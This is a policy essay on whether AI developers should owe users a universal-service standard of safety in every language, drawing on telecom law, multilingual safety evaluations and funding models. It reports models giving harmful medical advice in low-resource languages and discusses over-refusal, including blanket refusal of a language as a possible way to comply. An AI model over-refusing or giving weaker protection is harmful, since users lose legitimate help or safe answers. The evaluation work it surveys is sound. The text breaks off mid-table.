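# Should AI Safety Meet a Universal Service Standard Across Languages and Regions?

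## What universal service means and how it could apply to AI safety

Universal service is the principle that a company supplying something people depend on, such as post, telephone or broadband, should supply it to everyone in a territory at a decent standard and an affordable price. That includes customers who cost more to reach than they pay. Many governments have written the principle into telecommunications law. AI companies offer chatbots in far more languages than they test for safety, which raises the question of whether they should similarly owe users a set level of protection whatever language a person writes in.

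A 2025 test shows how the safety of AI answers can differ between languages. Taraaz, a non-profit that studies the human rights effects of technology, and Respond Crisis Translation, whose linguists work with refugees and asylum seekers, asked three AI models typical refugee questions in English, Arabic, Farsi, Pashto and Sorani Kurdish. One question came from a person with chest pain, night sweats and weight loss who could not see a doctor because they had no immigration papers. According to Respond Crisis Translation's *Lost in AI mistranslation*, every run in a language other than English produced a list of herbal remedies. In English, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash sometimes refused to give the list, warned that the symptoms were serious and advised medical care, but it never did so in Pashto, Arabic or Kurdish.

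The English protection was also unreliable, and developers have released stronger models since. The comparison rests on a modest amount of evidence. Taraaz's *Multilingual Humanitarian Response Eval (MHRE)* (2025) contains 655 evaluations built from 120 prompts and graded by native speakers. The testers also could not see what Google had trained or checked in Pashto before release. Still, the pattern is what one would expect if engineers had built and tested the protection mainly in English.

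### Safety tuning and the languages it reaches

Chatbots run on large language models, which acquire most of their abilities by learning to predict the next piece of text in an enormous body of writing. After this stage alone, a model will continue instructions for making a poison as readily as a soup recipe. Developers then train it further on examples and ratings of good and bad answers. Safety tuning is the part of this further training that teaches a model to handle harmful or sensitive requests well. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 5 describes the same sequence, including the use of paid workers who choose between answers and try to provoke bad ones. It also briefly mentions that output quality varies by language.

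A safeguard is any protection against harmful output, whether developers train it into the model or add it around the model. One common type of added safeguard is the guardrail, a second program that checks questions or answers against a written policy. Guardrails can also be inconsistent across languages. *Evaluating Multilingual, Context-Aware Guardrails*, a post on the Mozilla.ai blog, describes a test of three guardrails on answers to asylum seekers' questions. In more than a third of cases, the score from one guardrail, Glider, differed by at least two points on a five-point scale when the same policy was written in Farsi instead of English.

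Developers usually report two numbers. The harmless response rate is the share of harmful test requests to which a model responds without facilitating the harm. The over-refusal rate is the share of legitimate requests it declines because they resemble harmful ones, such as a nurse's question about a fatal dose. Neither number means much alone, because a model that refuses every request has a perfect harmless response rate but is useless. One can also improve while the other worsens. Anthropic found that its Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious coding requests much more reliably than the model before it, but also over-refused more.

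Safety quality is how reliably a system avoids causing or assisting harm while still answering legitimate requests in a given language and place. Place matters because the same advice can be sound for one reader and dangerous for another. Respond Crisis Translation recorded a Farsi answer in which the model advised a political refugee to contact the Iranian embassy. This is ordinary consular advice for most Iranians abroad, and it would probably pass a general-purpose safety test.

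Languages get unequal shares of all this work, partly because they have unequal amounts of text. A low-resource language is one with little digital text and few labelled datasets, however many people speak it. Swahili and Burmese each have tens of millions of speakers, but *Mind the (Language) Gap* (2025), a white paper from Stanford University's AI institute, HAI, reports that data in both is scarce and represents the language and its culture poorly. Someone who speaks Swahili at home may study, work and go to court in English, and so write little in Swahili. Labelled data is even scarcer, because somebody has to pay people who know the language to mark thousands of answers as safe or harmful. *IndicSafe* (2026) tests ten models in 12 South Asian languages, which together have over 1.2 billion speakers but are still underrepresented in training data.

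Safety tuning in English partly carries over to a model's other languages. The measured gaps vary in size. In the joint exercise behind *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), other languages lagged slightly behind English. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) found a larger gap in a small open model, which gave no unsafe answers to 75 English prompts but between five and eight in each of five other languages. Researchers have been slow to study these gaps. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed nearly 300 publications and found that the field centres on English and that the gap in research between languages is growing.

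### From a telephone slogan to a legal duty

The phrase "universal service" comes from Theodore Vail, president of the American telephone company AT&T, who put the slogan "One System, One Policy, Universal Service" into the company's annual report for 1907. AT&T's Bell system was then competing with thousands of independent telephone companies. Between 1900 and 1915, at least 45 percent of American cities with more than 5,000 people had competing exchanges, and subscribers to one could not call subscribers to another. About 13 percent of users, mostly businesses, paid for two telephones.

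The communications scholar Milton Mueller (1997), in *Universal Service*, argued that Vail's slogan was a response to this split and had nothing to do with subsidised access. Vail's 1910 report described a system in which any subscriber of any exchange could speak to any other. Vail reasoned that a telephone gains value with each person it can reach, so a divided network wastes value, and he proposed a single regulated monopoly as the remedy. Promising a telephone in every home would have been a poor argument for a monopoly, because competition was already spreading telephones quickly and Bell charged more than its rivals. Mueller also found that the Communications Act of 1934, which later writers treat as the founding law of affordable service for all, never uses the words "universal service" and created no subsidy. On his account, AT&T gave the phrase its modern meaning in the 1970s, when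 it needed to defend its monopoly against new competitors, and Congress then wrote that meaning into law.

Some evidence points the other way. Vail wrote in 1910 that "some sort of a connection" should be within everyone's reach, which Mueller dismisses as a vague concession to the independents, and historians with Bell support have disputed Mueller's whole reading. Mueller also had a policy case to make, that rivalry between unconnected networks spread the telephone better than regulated monopoly did. The documents from 1907 to 1910 still support the narrower claim that the quarrel was over connection. "Universal service" can therefore mean one network for all or affordable access for all, and a proposal about AI safety draws on the second meaning. Such a proposal should also take into account that a dominant company found this public-spirited phrase useful for keeping competitors out.

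The second idea became American law with the Telecommunications Act of 1996. The act, now part of the U.S. Code's *Title 47—Telecommunications*, requires the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the national regulator, to base its policy on a list of principles. One is that people in rural areas and areas that are expensive to serve should have services "reasonably comparable" to those in cities, at "reasonably comparable" rates. The act defines universal service as "an evolving level" of service, which the FCC resets periodically after considering, among other things, whether a service is essential to education, public health or public safety and whether a substantial majority of households have chosen to buy it.

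The European Union's *Universal Service Directive* (2002), since repealed, set out a minimum range of services that everyone, regardless of location, should be able to get at a specified quality and an affordable price. At least one company had to meet every reasonable request for a fixed connection, and the connection had to be fast enough for functional internet access. The preamble, which EU Monitor reproduces, acknowledges that this may mean serving some people at prices the market would not produce.

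### Obligation, fund and build-out mandate

Lawmakers have used three instruments to pursue these aims, and people often confuse them. A universal service obligation is a legal duty on a provider to offer a defined service to everyone in an area at a set quality and an affordable price. Under the European directive, governments could designate one or more companies to meet this obligation so that the whole country was covered.

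A universal service fund is a pool of money, usually raised by a levy on providers, that pays for service where the market would not supply it. In the United States, all carriers that provide interstate service must contribute, except very small ones, and only carriers approved by regulators may draw support. USAC, which administers the American fund, lists four programmes in *Universal Service*, one each for low-income customers, schools and libraries, high-cost areas and rural health care. Some governments award subsidies by reverse auction, in which the bidder that asks for the smallest subsidy wins and must provide the service.

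A build-out mandate is a condition in a licence or subsidy contract that requires a company to extend its network to a stated share of people or territory by a set date. For example, a mobile licence might require coverage of 95 percent of the population within five years. Unlike a universal service obligation, the mandate has a deadline and a coverage map, and it ends once the company has built what it promised.

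Governments can combine these instruments freely. An obligation without a fund leaves the company, and in practice its other customers, to bear the cost. Under the European directive, if regulators found that the duty unfairly burdened a company, the government could compensate it from public money or spread the net cost across the industry.

### What a rule for AI would have to specify

Few authors have proposed a universal service obligation for AI safety by that name, so examining one means working out its terms from telecommunications law and related AI proposals. Telecommunications statutes settle five matters that a rule for AI would also need to settle.

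A universal service standard for AI safety must specify who has to comply with it. A telephone company owns the line into the house, whereas a chatbot for refugees may involve a developer that trained the model, a charity that built a service on top of it and a separate supplier of guardrails. The developer controls how the model is tuned, but the charity knows who the users are. If anyone can download the model's weights, the developer may not know where it is running. Telecommunications law also exempts small firms from some burdens, and regulators would have to decide whether a start-up with one AI model should have the same obligations as Google.

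A universal service standard for AI safety must define which languages and countries count as served. Anthropic's *Multilingual support* documentation states that Claude handles most world languages that use standard Unicode characters, the common encoding for the world's scripts. It gives scores for only 15 languages, on a test of knowledge rather than safety, so it is unclear whether the served languages are those 15 or "most world languages". If the law counts only the languages a company advertises, the company can shorten its list while the model still replies in all of them. Counting every language in which the model can produce a readable sentence would make the list very long. A minimum number of users per language would fall in between, but regulators would need usage figures that companies rarely publish. The standard must define served countries separately, because Arabic speakers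 in Morocco and Iraq have different laws, clinics and dangers.

A universal service standard has to define the required quality as a number, or at least as something an inspector can check, and specify whether it is a minimum or parity. It also has to settle who pays. The developer can pay, a levy can spread the cost across the industry, or taxpayers can fund it, as Stanford HAI implies when it asks funders and policymakers to subsidise computing and data for low-resource languages.

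Somebody must also check whether providers meet the standard. The European Union required designated companies to publish their performance and let regulators set targets and order independent audits at the company's expense. For AI, the cheap way to check thousands of answers is to use an automated judge, a language model that grades another model's responses. In the refugee study, human graders flagged differences in tone and empathy in 241 cases, while the automated judge flagged 159. The judge also credited some answers with safety warnings they did not contain.

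Universal service laws mostly aim to get a service to people who lack it. Speakers of Sorani Kurdish already have the chatbot, which answers in Sorani at no extra charge, but they lack the protection that English speakers get. A duty to offer a language is therefore separate from a duty to make an offered language safe. If a law imposed only the duty to offer, companies could meet it with more chatbots like the one that recommended herbal remedies. They could comply with a safety duty alone by blocking Sorani altogether, leaving its speakers with English, a weaker model or nothing. Telephone law prevents this kind of withdrawal by tying quality to a duty to connect. Lawmakers would have to decide whether a rule for AI should do the same.

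### A minimum or parity

A minimum safety standard requires safety quality in every served language to meet a set level. A parity standard requires it to be within a set distance of safety quality in the best-served language. As an example, three imaginary models each serve two languages, with a minimum harmless response rate of 90 percent and a parity margin of three percentage points.

| Model | English | Swahili | Minimum of 90% | Parity within 3 points |
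|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 99% | 94% | Met | Missed |
| B | 88% | 86% | Missed in both languages | Met |
| C | 99% | 97% | Met | Met |

Model A satisfies the minimum, yet it fails on six in a hundred harmful requests in Swahili and one in a hundred in English. That is a gap of only five percentage points, but the failure rate is six times as high in Swahili. Model B treats its users almost equally but protects neither group well enough. Parity has another weakness, which is that the developer of model A could comply by letting English performance fall to 97 percent, which would help nobody. But a parity standard tightens automatically as English improves, while a fixed minimum stays the same until someone revises it.

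Either standard would also need a limit on over-refusal. Otherwise a developer could raise the Swahili figure by having the model decline anything that mentions medicine, and Swahili speakers would get a safer but much less useful product. *IndicSafe* found that some models already refuse harmless prompts in low-resource scripts.

Telecommunications law contains both types. The European directive set a minimum for the general public, but for disabled users it asked for access "equivalent" to what others enjoyed, which is parity. The American phrase "reasonably comparable" is a parity standard that doesn't specify how large a gap is allowed, and this omission led to a dispute. A U.S. Senate committee report says that in 2001 a federal appeals court sent the FCC's funding decision back and told the agency to explain how its programme produced comparable rates in rural and urban areas. A parity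 rule for AI that required "comparable" safety without specifying a margin or a test would invite the same dispute.

### Four positions

People who agree that safety quality differs between languages can disagree about the remedy. Supporters of a binding minimum would legally require every developer to reach a set safety quality in each language it serves. Others would have AI companies pay into a shared fund for test data, native-speaker graders and tuning in languages where no single company has much reason to spend. Advocates of voluntary commitments and disclosure would ask developers to set their own targets and publish results for each language, and would rely on customers, researchers and the press to punish poor results. Defenders of local standards doubt that any worldwide measure can capture what is harmful in a particular place, and would let each country or language community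 write its own tests and decide who runs them.

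## The case for a binding minimum in every language served

Few authors call for a binding minimum in every language served. Several want companies to measure and publish safety quality in each language, and some want consequences for failure in particular uses. Anyone who wants a general legal minimum has to build the argument from their work and from the economics of small markets.

### The nearest proposals

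Olofsson (2025), in *When AI Can’t Understand Your Language, Democracy Breaks Down*, comes closest to proposing a binding minimum for every language served. Olofsson works on AI governance at the United Nations but wrote in a personal capacity. The proposal would require developers to report accuracy and safety figures for every language they claim a system supports. A model that missed minimum thresholds could not get approval for sensitive uses such as content moderation and civic information. The thresholds would apply only to those uses, so a general chatbot that answers a refugee's medical question might not have to meet them. Approval also requires a regulator that licenses uses of AI, and Olofsson does not describe one.

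Computer scientists have made a similar case to their own field. *Breaking the Dual Curse of Multilingual AI Requires Socio-Technical Guardrails* (Lucas, Irikefe and colleagues, 2026) calls for "universal floors" on the most serious harms, such as child sexual abuse material and weapons instructions, and would let affected communities define the rest. The researchers want regulators to make developers of widely used systems report safety results for each language, but they would not legally require models to meet the safety thresholds. If a model misses one, they ask only that its developer disclose this in the model card, the document that describes a model's tests and limits.

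In *Towards Safe Multilingual Frontier AI* (2024), Kanepajs, Ivanov and Moulange proposed that the European Union make developers of the most powerful models report how well their safeguards work in all languages. They also considered requiring a specific score, but decided against it for the time being because they thought it might be premature without an authoritative test. They expected the rule to tighten later, just as European emissions rules had moved from disclosure towards limits, so their objection to a binding minimum was about timing.

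Civil society groups have mostly asked for outside scrutiny. In *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All*, an opinion article for Tech Policy Press, Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues (2026) set out what researchers and advocates concluded at a meeting during the India AI Impact Summit. They want evaluators who are independent of the companies, regular publication of detailed results, and tests that local experts help to design. A health test translated from English, for example, may contain little about tuberculosis, which is common in India. They point out that the companies' promise of multilingual testing at the summit is nonbinding, but they do not ask for a binding one. They would involve regulators in evaluation without giving them a required level of safety to enforce.

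In 2025, researchers at the AI company Cohere similarly recommended that policymakers support multilingual datasets, transparency and research. These measures would help a regulator to set a minimum but would not oblige companies to meet it.

The proposal that sounds most like universal service is Project Resilience's *Project Isonomia*, a plan for a "universal minimum" standard of access to AI. Its organisers hope to turn the standard into recommendations of the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, and to stop companies from shutting out whole countries. The standard concerns access, censorship and bias, so a chatbot could probably meet it in Pashto and still fail to tell someone with chest pain to see a doctor.

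### Why small languages get less safety work

Safety work in a language requires the developer to commission test questions, pay native speakers to grade the answers, and retune the model. Much of the cost is the same whether one million people use the language or fifty million, but the return, in customers kept and scandals avoided, grows with the number of users.

*Preference Externalities* (Waldfogel, 1999) describes how small groups fare in markets with large fixed costs. Someone in Fargo, North Dakota, who wants Afghan food will find a restaurant only if enough other people there want it too, because a restaurant has costs to cover before it serves a meal. In the 246 American radio markets Waldfogel studied, the number of stations aimed at black listeners rose with the black population but not with the white population.

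If AI safety works the same way, another hundred million English speakers will not fund safety testing in Swahili. The parallel is imperfect, because safety tuning in English partly carries over to other languages, whereas a country music station does little for people who want gospel. But Lucas and colleagues reach the same conclusion about incentives, arguing that unless multilingual safety is a core requirement, teams will "rationally underinvest in the long tail", meaning the thousands of languages with little data and commercial demand.

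In an invented example, safety work in one language costs $500,000 a year, and 2 million people use the product in that language. The work would earn the company an extra $0.10 per user, or $200,000 in all, so the company would lose $300,000 and declines to do it. But the total benefit, including the company's share, would be $0.60 per user, or $1.2 million, because most of the harm avoided would have fallen on users and the people around them. That is $700,000 more than the work costs.

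Dividing the fixed cost by the return per user gives a break-even point of 5 million users for the company ($500,000 / $0.10), but only about 833,000 for society ($500,000 / $0.60).

| Users of the language | Company's return | Benefit to everyone | Cost | Outcome without a duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | $50,000 | $300,000 | $500,000 | No safety work, and the benefit would not cover the cost |
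| 2 million | $200,000 | $1.2 million | $500,000 | No safety work, although it would be worthwhile |
| 6 million | $600,000 | $3.6 million | $500,000 | The company does the work unprompted |

The company's return is low partly because users cannot see what they are missing. A Pashto speaker who receives a list of herbal remedies has no English answer to compare it with, so the missing warning loses the developer few customers. If users in a poorer country also bring in half as much, the company's return might fall to $0.05 per user and its break-even point would double to 10 million users, though the harm to each user would be no smaller.

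On these figures, a legal duty improves matters only for languages with between about 833,000 and 5 million users. Above that range the company would do the work anyway, and below it the work costs more than it is worth. The market-failure argument therefore supports a minimum only above a size threshold, and supporters of a minimum in every language served need a different argument for the smallest languages.

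The real cost of the work is uncertain, but it may be low. Kanepajs and colleagues cite an experiment in which 900 prompts, half of them requiring local knowledge, more than halved the success rate of attempts to get round a model's safeguards. They judge that writing such prompts for the EU's 24 official languages would cost a small fraction of what a leading model costs to develop, which already exceeded $100 million in 2024. If so, a duty would be a light burden on large developers, but the argument that fixed costs cause the gap in protection would be weaker. If the work cost $50,000 per language instead of $500,000, the invented company would break even at 500,000 users and should already be protecting its 2 million. If it still wasn't, the cause would more likely be neglect or a shortage of qualified graders than fixed costs.

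*Fixed Costs and the Product Market Treatment of Preference Minorities*, a later study of radio, also cautions that a market can serve small groups less without being biased against them, because serving a small group costs more per person. The case for intervention depends on the gap between the company's return and the total benefit, and nobody has measured that gap for AI safety. Even a large gap would not show that the company should pay, since a subsidy of slightly more than $300,000 would persuade the invented company to do the work without any legal duty.

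### What a company owes people who use the same product

In fairness, a company owes at least basic protection to speakers of every language it serves, and it should pay for that protection as it pays the other costs of selling a safe product. It offers one product under one name, so users reasonably assume that the protections come with it. But the protections are weaker in some languages, and most people do not choose their first language and cannot detect the difference. The company may still offer better features in some languages than in others, as long as every user gets the basic protection.

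Lucas and colleagues write that safety claims for a system marketed as multilingual should count as a "distributional promise", one that holds for each group of users and not just on average. *Bridging the Multilingual Safety Divide* (2026) adds that many people in poorer countries use models with safety filters designed in English, and that the resulting harm falls disproportionately on already marginalised communities. That makes the unequal protection harder to excuse as an ordinary difference in quality.

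Evidence from public life is less clear than advocates suggest. Olofsson cites an investigation by the campaign groups Global Witness and Foxglove, which found before Kenya's 2022 election that Facebook had approved advertisements containing explicit hate speech in Swahili. Facebook had also approved hate speech in English, so the case is better evidence of poor moderation than of unequal moderation. Facebook would have failed a binding minimum in both languages but might have passed a parity standard.

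European law gives the argument some support. Kanepajs and colleagues suggest that letting models fall below basic safety standards in some languages could lead to violations of Article 21 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which prohibits discrimination on grounds of language. English is the first language of fewer than 3 percent of people in the EU, so safeguards that work best in English give almost everyone there weaker protection. Because the charter mainly binds EU institutions and governments applying EU law, Article 21 is more useful as a reason for lawmakers to act than as grounds for suing a developer. According to Olofsson, the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, requires no reports or guarantees of performance across users' languages except in a few consumer-facing cases.

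One difficulty with the fairness argument is that companies could try to meet it with a warning. If the unfairness is that people get less protection than they reasonably expect, a company could lower their expectations instead of improving the protection. Supporters can answer that a notice in an English model card is useless to a Sorani speaker who cannot read English, and that even a clear notice in Sorani leaves a person who has no doctor with bad medical advice. Regulators do not usually let a manufacturer sell dangerous wiring just because the box carries a warning. This reply is strong when the harm is serious but weaker when a response is only less tactful or less complete.

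The other difficulty is deciding what basic protection includes. The minimum that Lucas and colleagues propose covers harms that nearly every society condemns, so it avoids the charge of imposing one culture's values on another. But it would not cover the herbal remedies or the advice that a political refugee contact the Iranian embassy. A minimum that covered those answers would require judgements about medicine, law and local danger, and people in different places will dispute some of them. The easiest minimum to agree on would therefore leave out much of the harm that makes unequal protection seem unfair.

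### Harm that crosses languages

A weakness in one language can endanger people who do not speak it, because anyone who exploits the weakness can do harm elsewhere. Part of the benefit of safety work therefore does not depend on how many people use the language. Suppose protecting the invented language also prevents $200,000 of harm to outsiders each year. Society's break-even point then falls from 833,000 users to ($500,000 − $200,000) / $0.60 = 500,000. If the work prevents $500,000 of harm to outsiders each year, it is worthwhile however few users there are. Preventing harm to outsiders can thus justify protection in the small languages that the market-failure argument leaves out.

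Developers accept some of this reasoning. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief from an industry body for leading AI developers, covers AI help with making weapons of mass destruction and carrying out serious cyberattacks. It suggests full testing in priority languages, more basic coverage in others and a "minimum safety floor" for low-resource languages. The floor is voluntary, and the brief does not quantify it. The brief also recommends broader language coverage for deliberate misuse than ordinary usage would justify. Kanepajs and colleagues make a similar distinction in their proposed law, which would require reports on ability in the EU's 24 official languages but reports on safeguards in every natural language.

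Spillover concerns only a few severe kinds of misuse, so it is no reason to improve everyday medical or legal answers. A developer could also remove the danger to outsiders by making the model refuse nearly everything in a small language, so a minimum based on spillover alone would especially need a limit on over-refusal.

### Whether a weak service is better than none

Critics of a binding minimum can reply that a service with weaker protection is better than no service. A Sorani speaker may use a chatbot to translate a letter from a landlord or help a child with homework. If the developer blocks Sorani because the model misses the required score, that person loses this help because of a risk that may never arise.

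Supporters usually answer that the duty would apply only to languages a company chooses to serve, just as kitchen hygiene rules apply only to those who choose to open a restaurant. This resolves the company's complaint that the law forces it to enter unprofitable markets. It does much less for the Sorani speaker, who worries that the company will choose not to serve Sorani.

A better reply is that a weak service can do harm that its users cannot see. *Lost in the Tower of Babel* (Mukherjee, Meng and Anastasopoulos, 2026) tested five leading models in 203 languages on tasks such as translation, storytelling and writing code from instructions. The study expressly allowed the models to decline tasks they could not do reliably, but in most cases they responded more than 94 percent of the time, and often more than 98 percent. Far fewer of the responses were correct. People who get a fluent wrong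 answer are less likely to look for help elsewhere than people who get a refusal. The study measured competence, not safety, so it supports this reply only indirectly.

Olofsson's design would reduce the loss to users. If thresholds apply only to sensitive uses, a model that fails them in Sorani can still translate letters and help with homework. However, the developer would then have to recognise medical or legal questions in a language its model handles badly, which a weak model is likely to get wrong.

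### What counts as a served language

Companies often make no identifiable choice about which languages to serve, although the reply that they may choose their languages assumes that they do. A model trained on text from across the web picks up many languages without anyone deciding to offer them, and Mukherjee and colleagues found that no major provider publishes a complete list of the languages it supports.

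The researchers instead asked each model to list its supported languages, using 20 differently worded requests in English. Across all 20 answers, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite listed 18 languages, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 each listed 187. Llama 4 Maverick's list ranged from one language to 183 depending on the wording. The researchers then had each model write a sentence in every language it had listed and ran the sentences through a program that identifies languages. For Llama, 134 languages passed at least once, but only English passed in all 20 rounds. Newer models may be more consistent, but a model's list is not a record of the languages its developer intended to support, and a regulator could not base a legal duty on it.

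A company's published list would be firmer, but it would not show that the model is reliable in those languages. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) compared how models reason about moral questions in different languages and found persistent gaps between English and languages such as Arabic and Hindi, even in model families advertised as broadly multilingual. Many people also mix languages within a message, such as Hindi and English in India. A list of separate languages does not settle whether such a message counts as Hindi, English or neither.

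The law could instead treat a language as served whenever the model usually answers in it. That rule would cover nearly all of the 203 languages Mukherjee and colleagues tested, judging by the response rates they recorded. At the hypothetical price of $500,000 per language, safety work in 200 languages would cost $100 million a year, mostly for languages that bring in little revenue. Mukherjee and colleagues would rather have providers publish a list of supported languages for each version of a model, and have the model explicitly decline requests in any other language. Providers would then be choosing which languages to serve, but speakers of unlisted languages would lose answers that are sometimes good.

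A tiered duty would avoid some of these costs. Lucas and colleagues would start with about 20 languages in which people already use AI widely. Lawmakers could require the full minimum in those languages. In any other language the model answers in, they could require a narrower minimum against the gravest harms and a warning in the user's own language. This rule would be cheaper and easier to enforce than one minimum for all, but it would give the least protection to speakers of smaller languages, who have the strongest claim to it in fairness.

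## The case for a shared fund

Much of the work of making a model safe in Swahili, such as writing test questions and training native speakers to grade the answers, is the same for every developer. Supporters of a shared fund want the industry to pay for this work once and let every developer use the results, though each developer would still tune its own model.

Several organisations want collective spending on AI in neglected languages, though most care more about making AI useful than making it safe. None proposes a levy on AI companies, so anyone designing a safety fund has to look for models in telecommunications law and in the donor funds that already pay for language data.

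### Who wants collective spending, and on what

*A Roadmap for AI That Speaks the World's Languages*, a blog post from the Center for Global Development, a think tank, makes the economic argument most fully. It argues that AI companies are centralised, but only local people can tell whether a system understands their language and circumstances. It therefore recommends central funding that pays dispersed communities for language data, perhaps through prizes or advance market commitments, in which funders promise to buy a product before anyone makes it. An advance market commitment helped bring pneumococcal vaccines to millions of children. The post mentions mistranslated medical advice, but its goal is useful services in fields such as health and farming, and it proposes no safety tests. It also acknowledges that its market design is incomplete.

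*Building Safer AI for All Languages* (Song, Cho and colleagues, 2026) is an article from the UN Development Programme (UNDP) and South Korea's AI Safety Institute. It says that most low-resource languages still cannot be systematically tested for safety, because test results mean little when the model barely understands the question. It proposes working in phases, from recognising a script to following instructions and eventually to full safety monitoring. It also calls for safety evaluation in many languages during AI development, measurable thresholds for language support, and investment in data that communities gather themselves. It does not say who should pay. The phased approach also implies that in some languages a safety fund would have to buy ordinary language data before safety testing could begin.

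Community groups already do some of this work. Masakhane is a grassroots network of researchers in African languages. *Linguistic Diversity* (Chair, 2026), an interview with the director of its languages hub, calls on funders to pool resources and build on existing projects. The interview discusses safeguards for consent and control over data but says little about testing models. Microsoft's *LINGUA Africa Open Call*, for a grant programme the company runs with the hub and other donors, covers access and practical use but does not mention safety. Masakhane members have nonetheless helped to build one of the largest safety datasets for African languages. AI4Bharat, a research centre at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, aims for parity between Indian languages and English, according to CeRAI's *AI4Bharat*. It treats its open tools and data as a public good, and Shaastra's *Marking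 benchmarks* reports that the centre is developing tests of both safety and ability in the Indian context.

### What developers can share

The African dataset shows which parts of safety work can serve many companies. *AfriGuard* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) provides about 2,000 prompts for each of ten languages, including Hausa, Wolof and isiZulu. An AI model drafted local scenarios, with two harmless and two harmful requests for each, and native speakers checked and labelled them. Any developer can run these prompts through its own model and reuse the translations and the instructions to graders. Other testers could also adopt the project's small program trained to recognise refusals in these languages.

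Trained native-speaking evaluators are a slightly different case, because an hour that a Wolof speaker spends grading one company's model can't be spent on another's. But companies can share the cost of recruiting and training her, and steady work from several of them would make it easier to keep an experienced team together.

Tuning is much harder to share, because the same data can affect two models differently. Azime and colleagues trained two small open models on their dataset in two ways. The plain version paired requests with suitable answers. The structured version also trained the model to label each request as safe or unsafe and name the type of risk before answering. An automated judge then scored each model's safety in the African languages out of 100.

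| Model | Before tuning | Plain version | Structured version |
|---|---|---|---|
| AfriqueQwen3.5 4B | 50.5 | 73.9 | 38.5 |
| Tiny Aya Earth | 50.3 | 68.7 | 66.4 |

The structured version helped one model and harmed the other. A fund could therefore supply the data, but each developer would still have to find out what works on its own system. Both models were small, and larger ones may respond more predictably.

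### Why separate spending is wasteful

Economists call something a public good if one person's use leaves just as much for everyone else and nobody can easily exclude those who do not pay. A test set meets the first condition. It meets the second only if its owner releases it, which is why International Policy Digest describes language data as "often excludable" unless policy pushes towards openness. A company that pays for a Yoruba test set and publishes it helps its competitors for free. If it keeps the set private, the next company that needs one has to pay for the same work.

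Suppose five developers each spend $250,000 on a Yoruba test set. Together they spend $1.25 million, when $250,000 would have bought one set for all of them. The other $1 million has some benefit, since five independent teams will find some failures that one would miss, but it would do more good in four languages that have no test set at all. In a small language, it is more likely that none of the five pays, because each can wait for another to go first.

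Research on African languages already shows some of this scattering. Azime and colleagues list three earlier safety test sets that cover African languages and say that such sets typically contain only a few hundred examples per language. Mitesh Khapra, the head of AI4Bharat, makes a similar case for education in The Week's *New multi-lingual AI stack from IIT Madras aims to personalise education* (2026), where he describes a common layer that saves Indian institutions from duplicating each other's work.

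### How an AI fund would run

A legislature would begin by setting a levy, for example a fixed share of each developer's AI revenue above a threshold high enough to exempt small firms. Revenue is fairly easy to audit, but a levy on it would miss a company that gives its models away and earns money elsewhere. Lawmakers might need a separate charge for such companies, based on the number of users or the computing power used in training.

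The fund would then publish a priority list of languages. A sensible ranking would weigh how many people use AI in a language, how badly models behave in it and how serious the likely harm is. Ranking by number of speakers alone would send money to languages that companies already have good reason to cover.

It matters who controls this list. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) describes an international safety exercise in which Kenya annotated and analysed the Kiswahili answers but Singapore supplied the instruments that defined harm. The Kenyan team found models giving partial harmful instructions despite a disclaimer, but it worked within categories that others had chosen. A fund run by the companies that pay for it, or by a few rich governments, would probably repeat that arrangement. Speakers of the languages would need seats on its board. They would also need the right to refuse,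 because some elders, as Chair describes, do not want their language digitised at all.

Next, the fund would invite bids for each language. The Lacuna Fund, a pool of donor money for machine-learning datasets in poorer countries, is a working model. Under its *Request for Proposals* (2024), the lead bidder must have its headquarters in the country or region where it will collect the data. A panel of experts chooses the winners, and its members cannot bid in a round they judge. Potential bidders seem plentiful. Brittle Paper's *Masakhane Names 26 Grantees for LINGUA Africa* (2026) reports more than 800 applications for 26 awards, though these were for language projects in general.

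A reverse auction would suit this work badly, because the lowest bidder may simply translate an English test. *AI Safety Benchmark Datasets in Hindi* (2024), by the Indian group Tattle Civic Tech, describes a sample of Hindi prompts that another vendor had made for MLCommons, an industry consortium that publishes AI tests. The Hindi was too formal, and several prompts concerned prejudice against Black or Jewish people, who are not the main targets of hatred in India. Tattle instead asked 24 experts, including journalists and social workers, to write prompts from experience. Their prompts covered caste insults and forms of sexual violence that the vendor's sample had left out.

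The winning team would deliver a test set, a grading guide and trained graders. The fund would hold back part of the payment until the work passed inspection, because even a careful project can vary in quality between languages. In Azime and colleagues' dataset, native speakers rated about 99 percent or more of the scenarios plausible in nine of the ten languages, but only 85 percent in Wolof.

People outside the winning team would have to do that inspection. The Center for Global Development suggests using several reviewers from culturally similar but geographically dispersed communities, so that friends cannot easily approve each other's work. The fund would then run the finished test on each developer's model and publish the scores. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that the law should insulate publicly funded evaluators from the companies they evaluate.

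At present the money often comes from those companies. Google's charitable arm supported Azime and colleagues' work, and AI4Bharat acknowledges computing credits and research grants from Microsoft, Google and Nvidia. There is no sign that Google's funding biased the African results, in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna scored well above Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash. But a donor who dislikes the results can stop giving, and a legal levy would remove that option.

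### What it would cost

Suppose the shared work costs $600,000 a year in each of 100 languages, an invented starting point. The fund would need $60 million a year, or 0.06 percent of an industry revenue of $100 billion.

Real projects suggest that $600,000 is too high. The Lacuna Fund planned to divide about $1 million in its 2024 round into six to eight grants of up to $100,000 and two or three of between $100,000 and $250,000, and some such projects cover several languages. Microsoft and its partners suggest up to $100,000 in cash, plus the same in computing credits, for projects that build models or tests. Checking text costs even less. *InstructLR* (2025), a method for making training data in low-resource languages, assumes $0.40 for a professional to correct one question-and-answer pair, or $20,000 for 50,000 pairs. At that rate, one pass over 2,000 prompts would cost $800, so most of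 the budget must go on expertise, management and quality control.

A better estimate combines the top of the Lacuna Fund's range with the cost of grading. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a safety test for South-East Asian languages, paid its annotators $18 an hour. The number of models and the time per answer below are assumptions.

| Item | Basis | Cost per language per year |
|---|---|---|
| New test set | Largest Lacuna Fund grant | $250,000 |
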